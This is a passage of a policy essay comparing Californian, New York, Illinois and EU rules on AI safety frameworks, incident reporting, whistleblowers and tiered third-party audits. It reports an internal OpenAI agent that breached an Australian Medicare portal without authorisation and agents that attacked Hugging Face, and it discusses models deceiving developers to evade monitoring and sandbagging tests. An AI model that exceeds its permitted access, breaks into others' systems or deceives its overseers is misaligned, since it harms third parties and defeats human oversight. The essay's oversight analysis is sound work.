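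SB 53 would not have prevented a change like this, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish their reasons. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's reading, the law also lets a company state from the start that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important.

Publication still had some value in Anthropic's case. Journalists could compare the old and new policies and report what Anthropic had removed, and legislators learned that at least one leading company would not promise to stop alone. If Anthropic had kept the policy private, few outsiders would have known that the pledge existed or that it had ended. A law that forbade developers to weaken their promises would give them another reason to promise very little.

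A legislature could instead set a minimum. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal standards that every published framework would have to meet. Government examiners and accredited private firms would check compliance, and what the private firms learned would inform the next round of standards. Developers could change their methods as long as they still met the minimum.

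A minimum standard written by officials would close the gap that Anthropic's change exposed, but it would also bring back some of the problems with checklists. If the standard were general, a company could argue that it still complied after dropping a pledge, while a detailed standard would need constant revision as models changed. The proposal's standards cycle might make revision routine, but the government would have to complete each cycle faster than Europe's standards bodies completed theirs.

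### Nobody routinely checks the documents

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions, and therefore to reach only fairly egregious cases. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law also gives members of the public no right to sue over a missing or false document.

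Outsiders can catch some problems by reading what developers publish. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run trials with human novices before any release, then describes only automated tests in the transparency report for its next model. Anyone who reads both documents can see the contradiction and complain. But if the developer reports that the trials took place and went well, a reader cannot tell whether that is true, or whether the developer chose volunteers who were unlikely to succeed.

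Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about the law, which they describe as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. They also admit that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that much of the capacity for verification has yet to be built. The state can act on evidence of a breach, but it has no regular way to get it.

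New York has a partial answer. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the office created by the act will review large developers' safety frameworks with help from a new research centre at Binghamton University. The centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently.

In New York, somebody will at least be responsible for reading the documents. Specialists who read several companies' frameworks together should notice when one company's threshold is much looser than the others', which a busy prosecutor might miss. Whether they can do more depends on their access. With only the published documents and the public version of a model, the centre could test the model's behaviour but could not confirm what the developer's staff did before release. Illinois has gone further and will require independent audits.

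### Some facts are too dangerous to publish

The most useful details in a safety report are often the riskiest to publish. Ways around a model's safeguards are one example. A breakdown of where a model helps most with a biological weapon could also show an attacker which parts of the work to give it, and a thorough account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

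Leaving these details out makes the documents safer to publish but harder to judge. A sentence such as "we tested the model for biological risk and found the safeguards adequate" reveals nothing dangerous, but it gives a specialist almost no specifics to evaluate.

One way around this is for developers to send the details to the government in confidence, as they do under the EU's code. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. A small state could then see the reports without building its own secure system. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to report confidentially to the federal government on how far AI is automating their own research, both every quarter and after any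 material change. The government would publish only an annual summary across companies.

Confidential reports solve the security problem but lose much of what made the restaurant grades and pollution figures work, because customers and investors can't react to information they never see, and a summary across companies doesn't show which developer is careless. As with the EU's code, the reports' effect then depends on the officials who read them.

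### Free speech challenges

American developers can also argue that a duty to publish violates their right to free speech. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argues that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets.

The outcome of xAI's challenge to AB 2013 will be an uncertain guide to how SB 53 would fare in court. AB 2013 mainly requires developers to disclose facts about data, which is easier to defend than requiring opinions about catastrophic risk, as SB 53 also does. But SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so xAI's trade-secret argument would be weaker against it.

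An earlier case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), may be more relevant. A federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force the social media company X to report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI developer could raise a similar objection to a rule requiring it to explain what it considers a catastrophic capability. California could reply that a company's description of its own product's dangers is more like a safety label than a political opinion.

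A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act could leave developers with no state or federal duty to publish if judges struck down its transparency rules as compelled speech. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The version it discusses did not make the override depend on the federal duties surviving in court, so the state rules would remain blocked even after such a ruling. Adding one sentence to the bill to include that condition would prevent this.

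## Incident reports and protection for staff who raise concerns

A transparency report covers the dangers a developer thought to test for before it released a model. Incident reports can reveal the dangers it missed, because the duty to report starts when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. A legislature could require developers to tell the state within three days if a model breaks into someone else's computer. The legislature wouldn't need to predict how the model would do it, so the rule would stay useful longer than a list of tests for break-ins imagined in advance.

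But the law has to define an incident, and the definition can be too narrow from the start. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. It also notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Cybersecurity has the same problem. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

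*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers decide in advance which events count as incidents, then promptly notify the government when one happens. Developers could then update their definitions as quickly as the models change, but a company could also leave out the events it would least like to report.

### What counts as an incident

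California put the definition in the statute. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
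4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first three apply only after harm has occurred. If a spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt.

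The second event also reintroduces a list of foreseen hazards. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A model that injured hundreds of patients by giving dangerously wrong drug doses would fit none of these.

Illinois uses the same four events, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) shows. New York's definitions are very close to both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

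The EU's list of reportable incidents is wider. The AI Act covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

### Deadlines and what starts the clock

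| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary of the act | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
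| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The new AI office in the state's financial regulator | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In California and Illinois, a developer has only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, and it has to alert the police or another suitable safety authority.

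The EU's code gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines are shortest where officials might still contain the damage, even though a death is graver than many cyberattacks. Developers must also update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

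None of these reporting deadlines starts at the incident itself. California doesn't define "discovering", so a company could argue that it discovered an incident only when its lawyers decided that the event met the definition, weeks after an engineer noticed a strange log. The Illinois wording makes that argument harder, because what the engineer saw may already support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But under every version, a developer that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report.

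### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

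Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
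| 11 September | Staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

SB 53 was in force throughout but probably didn't require a report. The agent didn't touch any model weights, and nobody was hurt. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold.

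The remaining category, deception, covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's own controls. The agent got round blocks on the Australian portal, but public accounts don't describe it deceiving OpenAI in this way. OpenAI said the breach happened during an evaluation, but a task about medical spending doesn't look like a test designed to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests probably wouldn't apply. The category could still apply if OpenAI's logs show that the agent hid its actions. Officials would then have to decide whether its behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute doesn't explain.

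The Illinois definition leads to the same answer, and New York's very probably does too. Neither law was in force.

If the breach had counted as a reportable incident and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August, and a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August. Both deadlines would have been earlier if OpenAI had discovered the breach sooner. The EU's code would have required a report on a serious cybersecurity breach by 17 August, but it probably does not cover a minor breach in Australia by an unreleased model.

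Even a report filed with California on time might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or require anyone to warn the organisation whose computers the model entered.

The dates also show that a deadline alone can do little. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia, and 54 of them passed before 12 August, the latest date on which it could have discovered the breach. Counted from that date, a 15-day limit would have cut the delay by 14 days, and a 72-hour limit would have cut it by 26. Better monitoring could have cut it by far more. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

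SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them decide how thoroughly to look for them. A written plan also doesn't guarantee a quick response. In the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told the Australian parliament that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring had let OpenAI alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

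Kwon's explanation for the delay is a good argument for a legal duty to report. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to tell people early with partial information. SB 53's report form already allows this. It asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, and the developer can amend the report later.

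### Proposals for a wider definition

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This would fit the Medicare breach much better, although OpenAI could dispute whether aggregate statistics and file names are confidential. The proposal would also need a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

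In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but the legislature would have to change the definition.

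California can also act under older laws. Its Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Such a suit can punish a company afterwards, but it doesn't give the victim an early warning.

### Staff who know before the regulator does

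People at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least 29 days before the Australian government did. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. When a regulator can't see what happens inside a company, an employee may be the only one besides the company itself who can report an incident.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of its duties under the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but do not need proof.

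If an employee shows that protected conduct contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom the report accuses. Illinois will require much the same from January 2027 and will let staff use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. (Davis Wright Tremaine present the anonymous channel as an Illinois improvement on California, but SB 53 already requires it.)

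These protections have the same gap as the reporting duty. Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI had told the Attorney General in August that the company was taking too long to warn Australia. If the breach wasn't a critical safety incident, the delay didn't violate SB 53, and a breach involving a portal of aggregate statistics is hard to describe as a catastrophic danger. She might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of other legal violations. That law also matters for engineers who don't work on safety, because SB 53's protections don't cover them.

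New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, although Section 740 of the state's general labour law protects employees who report legal violations or substantial and specific dangers to public safety. The act doesn't require developers to tell staff about their rights or give them an anonymous reporting channel, and an engineer who fears for her job may not look for protection in a general statute.

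### Too few reports, or too many

Companies have reasons to report less than they should. A report can embarrass a developer and give the Attorney General material for a lawsuit, while a large developer that hides an incident risks a penalty of at most $1 million in California. Illinois raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. The more likely problem is that a developer decides in good faith that an event falls just short of the definition, as the Medicare breach probably did. California lets members of the public report incidents through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but people can report only the incidents they notice.

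A lower reporting threshold would capture more near misses, but also many trivial incidents. If developers had to report every run in which an agent bypassed a block, and this happened once in a million runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Officials could miss a serious incident among them, and companies might learn to hide bad news in routine filings.

In Australia, where nobody was expecting a report, OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require an investigation. Illinois will at least have money for the work, because large developers must pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs.

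In their November 2026 guide for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Sorting would let California lower its reporting threshold without giving every report the same attention.

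*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a scheme for sorting incident reports. Officials would first look for a few events, such as theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control, that justify immediate escalation even before anyone has confirmed harm. They would then check whether the remaining reports belonged to a pattern, rate the harm on a five-level scale, and keep reports of near misses that revealed a risk other developers might share.

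The check for patterns would matter most in a case like the Medicare breach, which would score low for harm if rated alone. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents took actions nobody intended, and an official who had all of those reports together would have good reason to escalate them.

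## How a third-party audit of an AI developer works

In a third-party audit, an outsider examines company records and systems that the public can't see. The audit therefore doesn't depend on someone inside the company deciding to speak, as incident reports and whistleblowers' tips do.

Suppose a developer announces that it ran trials with human novices before releasing a model, and that the model gave them little help with dangerous biology. An auditor could do verification, which means checking that a specific claim is true, by using the records to confirm that the trials took place and that the published figures match them. She could also do evaluation, which covers any test or analysis of a system or practice, by assessing whether the volunteers had enough skill for the result to be meaningful. A developer would fail the evaluation if its trials were weak, even if it passed the verification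 by reporting them honestly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for work that does both, with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, hardly anyone had audited a frontier developer when it was written. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer does, and companies often updated their models without inviting the evaluators back. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in auditing.

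### Why the whole company

Outsiders can test a developer's best-known model more easily than they can examine the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about that model and still mislead people about the company as a whole. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways an auditor can make it.

The auditor may pick the wrong system. Developers run many, including research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so even a fully accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed the agent.

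The system may also change after the test. A developer can keep the same model and make it riskier by connecting it to a new tool, loosening a filter or routing some requests to a different model. Nor do safe parts always make a safe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software breaks the job into many small steps. (The reverse happens too, when strong controls keep the risk from a worrying model low.)

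An auditor may examine the security of the public product but overlook the computers where the company trains and stores its models. Thieves have taken research from at least two frontier developers. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the public version's safeguards.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large, unannounced training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it. But an auditor with only a few weeks might do a poor job of examining the whole company. A single audit can therefore focus on one area, as long as the auditor explains how that area relates to the rest of the company.

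### Agreeing on scope and criteria

The audit starts with a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk, and the last two columns of the table show how far they think existing rules cover each one.

| Category | Examples | California's and New York's laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Criminals use a model for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons | Partly | Fully |
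| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files, or people lose control of it | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Somebody steals model weights or customers' data, or sabotages a model | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or it contributes to psychosis or self-harm | No | Partly |

("Fully" seems generous for California, where a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until somebody is hurt.)

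The categories were checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents that didn't fit were those that didn't involve a frontier model, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. The categories leave out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, because these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

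The auditor must be free to widen the scope if she finds something unexpected. Otherwise a company could limit the audit to the areas where it does well.

The auditor also needs criteria for what counts as good enough. These can come from laws, technical standards, common industry practice and the company's own promises, and experts can add more for new risks. But nobody has yet produced a widely accepted set with enough detail for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws contain few substantive standards and mostly require developers to have some kind of safety policy.

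The standard the auditor applies is the weakest part of the proposal to replace checklists with third-party audits, because she has a clear basis for judging a company only against its own promises. If she criticises it for falling short of good practice elsewhere, the company can reply that it never agreed to follow that practice.

### Testing and interviews

Before testing, an auditor can register her questions, measures and pass marks, as many scientists do, so that she can't adjust them to suit the results. She then needs access to the company's systems and documents. If the company withholds any of these without a good reason, she should assume the worst about them, as auditors in other fields do.

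Some of the testing repeats the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, said in an August 2025 technical report that outsiders might rerun only the results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Reruns often turn up mistakes in the original testing, or show that a small change in the wording of a question changes the model's score.

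An auditor who repeats a developer's test exactly can repeat its flaws, so the auditor also has to check what the test measures. A high score on questions about pathogens may show that a model could help build a biological weapon, or only that it knows microbiology. A hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles rather than the ability to break into real systems.

The auditor also runs her own tests. She can use questions the developer has never seen, try to get around the safeguards, and test a version with the safeguards switched off to find out how much harm the model could do if they failed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to read, keep or train on her questions without permission, because a model trained on them will score misleadingly well next time.

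Interviews help the auditor find out whether staff follow the written procedures. For example, a policy may give the head of safety the power to delay a release. The auditor can compare the release checklist and the record of decisions with what engineers tell her, and she might learn that the head of safety only heard of the release date after the company announced it.

### Corrections and the report

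The developer sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would allow this only at set points, to stop the developer from negotiating a better result. The auditor records the objections and the response to them, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes.

The company can also fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety, but it makes the published result less informative about how the company behaves when it isn't being audited. A developer that fixed 20 serious faults in the week before publication could receive much the same conclusion as one that had none.

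The auditor's report states the scope of the audit, its conclusions, the reasons for them, the level of confidence and what the company should improve. It also lists what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator get the full text. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Outsiders have to trust the auditor's judgement on the parts they can't read, so it matters who pays the auditor and who can discipline them.

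### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Readers could then distinguish between two auditors who both report that a developer's safeguards work, one after three weeks of testing and the other after three years with access to everything. The level isn't a safety rating, since an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

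Access accumulates, so each row of the table adds to the one above.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards on or off; its written-out reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells her, including how it trained the model | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
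| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings of key systems, with every safeguard removable; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | That her samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | The company's own tests gave the same results when she repeated them, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
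| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; all training data; detailed accounts of computing use; internal messages about safety and security; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works, nobody has tampered with the hardware supply chain, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
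| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that nobody can alter without leaving traces; buildings, at short notice; samples of hardware, which specialists take apart | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. One small team can do such an audit and can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. Some other professions wouldn't call this an audit, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company tells it.

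At AAL-2, the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She confirms that she is testing the model customers use, and checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An audit at this level should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company could probably still hide a whole system if it set out to.

AAL-3 replaces most of the sampling with access to everything. Several accredited auditors stay for years and review major decisions as managers make them. An oversight body can inspect the auditors' work. Even so, a reader who believes the company would exploit any chance to cheat might not rely on the result when the stakes are very high.

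AAL-4 is meant for that reader and borrows from arms control, with separate teams of auditors, surprise inspections, and rewards for staff who reveal hidden computing or thefts. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very loose. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heavier duties, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1 per cent of revenue, so the fee is unlikely to be the main objection. Staff time, delay and the exposure of secrets may matter more.

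Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The hardest problem is proving that nothing is missing, because an auditor can examine every system she knows about and still not know whether there is another. Someone can also switch off a safeguard in moments, or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A company could reduce the uncertainty by accounting for all its computing power, which would limit how large a hidden model could be. But the techniques for proving what a large cluster of chips has been used for aren't ready for use at the frontier.

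### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its security can stop organised criminals from stealing its model weights. Brundage and colleagues' description of the levels shows roughly what evidence each level would add, though they don't work through this case.

The auditor first has to make the claim precise enough to check. She needs to know how much money and skill the criminals have, whether they can bribe an employee, and whether the company means every copy of the weights or only those of its best-known model. She could use the measures that Nevo, Lahav and colleagues recommend as criteria, such as keeping few copies of the weights and limiting who can access them.

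At **AAL-1**, the auditor reads the security policy, asks the head of security who can copy the weights, and gets a signed statement that no theft has occurred. Her access to the model hardly helps, because querying it doesn't reveal who can copy the weights. If the policy limits access to 20 people and another document lists 200, she has found an obvious gap. Otherwise, she can conclude only that the company describes sensible protections for this model and that its documents don't contradict them.

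**AAL-2.** Security specialists join the auditor. They compare the list of people with access against a sample of logs, read the records of past incidents and ask engineers what shortcuts they take. They also try to break in with methods a criminal gang might use, such as fake emails and stolen passwords. They might find that 30 people kept their access after changing jobs. If the protections hold, the auditor can conclude that, in the systems she sampled, they worked as described during those months. A forgotten copy on a research computer or in a customer's data centre could still be much less protected.

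At **AAL-3**, the auditor can now list every copy she finds in the company and check how staff protect each one. Automatic monitoring alerts her when somebody makes another copy or changes who has access. She can conclude that the protections cover all the copies she knows about and have stayed in place since she arrived. She still relies on the monitoring system, and on hardware and open-source software that may have flaws nobody in the industry has noticed.

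At AAL-4, separate teams check one another's findings and visit data centres at short notice. Specialists examine the chips for tampering, and the access records show any attempt to alter them. Employees who expose a theft can claim a reward. The audit's conclusion should hold even if managers were trying to hide a break-in, though a completely new kind of attack could still succeed.

Even at AAL-4, the auditor's conclusion would cover only the company's defences against organised criminals. The auditor would have to separately test its defences against a foreign intelligence service, which has more money and patience.

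For a claim about the security of model weights, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably adds the most for its cost. The developer also wants its weights kept secure, so a false claim is more likely to be a mistake than a deception, and an AAL-2 auditor can find many mistakes. A developer has a stronger motive to hide a training run that breaks an agreement, so the expensive checks against deception would be worth more in that case.

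### Conclusions that expire

An audit takes time, and the models change while it is under way. Brundage and colleagues propose three main ways to keep audits from becoming outdated, as a checklist would.

Third-party audits let auditors choose their methods, so an auditor can replace an outdated test at her next visit without waiting for legislators. The goals of an audit would change slowly, with oversight from a public body, while the methods would change as often as necessary. However, two auditors may use different methods, which makes their results harder to compare and gives companies a reason to look for the more lenient auditor.

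Every conclusion also has conditions. The auditor might state that it applies to one version of a model, with certain filters on and no access to the web. If the developer connects the model to the web, the conclusion lapses or drops to a lower level until somebody reviews the change. The audit's conclusion would carry a warning, whereas readers can't easily tell when an old checklist certificate no longer applies.

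Finally, auditors would check some things more often than others. They would review management and safety culture once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a new review of whatever it affected. In the stolen-weights example, opening a new data centre should trigger a review, but changing the chatbot's colour scheme should not. Auditors would use software to continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as how a model responds to users, and to alert them.

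Many changes to an AI system fall between a small update and a new model, and there is no agreement yet on which ones are large enough to invalidate an audit's conclusions. Audits of frontier models would almost never be valid if every small update did so, but if only a new model did, a developer could loosen its filters and keep its clean report.

Somebody also has to notice the change. Auditors have so far reached only AAL-1, where they leave after a few weeks with no monitoring in place, so expiry depends largely on the developer honestly reporting changes. Researchers are working on ways to detect altered weights from outside by looking for a kind of fingerprint in a model's answers, but Brundage and colleagues found little research on detecting changes to its instructions or filters.

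(The definition of frontier AI in the proposal updates itself as well. It covers models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so it moves as the best models improve, unlike a compute threshold. It does need a supply of tests that can still tell the models apart.)

### The risks of letting auditors in

The access that makes an audit convincing also creates risks for the developer and the public. In February 2023 Meta shared a model called LLaMA with approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

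Auditors can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the model's weights, design and training data.

People don't use these terms consistently. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access but include those probabilities and the model's raw reasoning, both of which Hurel and colleagues count as grey-box. A developer and an auditor could therefore sign the same contract and expect different levels of access.

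The table shows the risks that Hurel and colleagues rate as high for four kinds of access, with some of the precautions they recommend.

| What the auditor can do | Risks rated high | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests to the model | Somebody learns how to get round its safeguards | Short testing periods; an agreed procedure for disclosing flaws |
| Read its internal workings, including weights | Theft of the weights; accidental exposure | Secure computing environments that don't allow anyone to export files |
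| Change its internal workings | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the audit | Changes only in an isolated environment; passwords that expire automatically |
| See the training data and methods | A rival reconstructs the model's abilities; accidental exposure | Access only to the parts she needs; techniques that hide individual records |

The ratings reflect expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. They also rate black-box access as a medium risk for theft, because someone can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Restricting auditors to the public interface would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

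Contracts can also require an auditor to pass a security check before she gets access, report any breach of her own systems and destroy the data afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from company mergers, in which a small team reads a rival's secrets in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. A company could also split the sensitive material among several auditors so that no single person could leak everything.

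Some security measures conflict with the auditor's independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their pattern of questions, which would help catch a thief. Brundage and colleagues don't want the company to watch the tests at all, because it could learn what the auditor is looking for and prepare for it next time. A neutral party could keep the logs, or software could flag an unusual volume of requests without showing anyone their content. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that nobody uses commercially.

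The risk of giving an auditor access also depends on what she is checking. To find out whether criminals could steal the model's weights, she needs access lists, logs and a tour of the data centre, but not a copy of the weights. This access is still risky, because criminals who couldn't get past the developer's security might try the auditor's. Hurel and colleagues rate access to the computing infrastructure as high-risk for stolen passwords, and consider it the hardest kind of access to detect and withdraw.

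I think these risks justify strict conditions on deep access, but not refusing it altogether. Developers already give their own employees much of the same access, and they can impose similar controls on a few auditors. The objection is strongest against white-box access for many outside teams at once, which AAL-3 and AAL-4 may eventually require.

### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes assessments much narrower than an audit of a whole company. It covers practices that member firms use or have considered using, and excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. According to the report, outside assessors can do three jobs for a developer.

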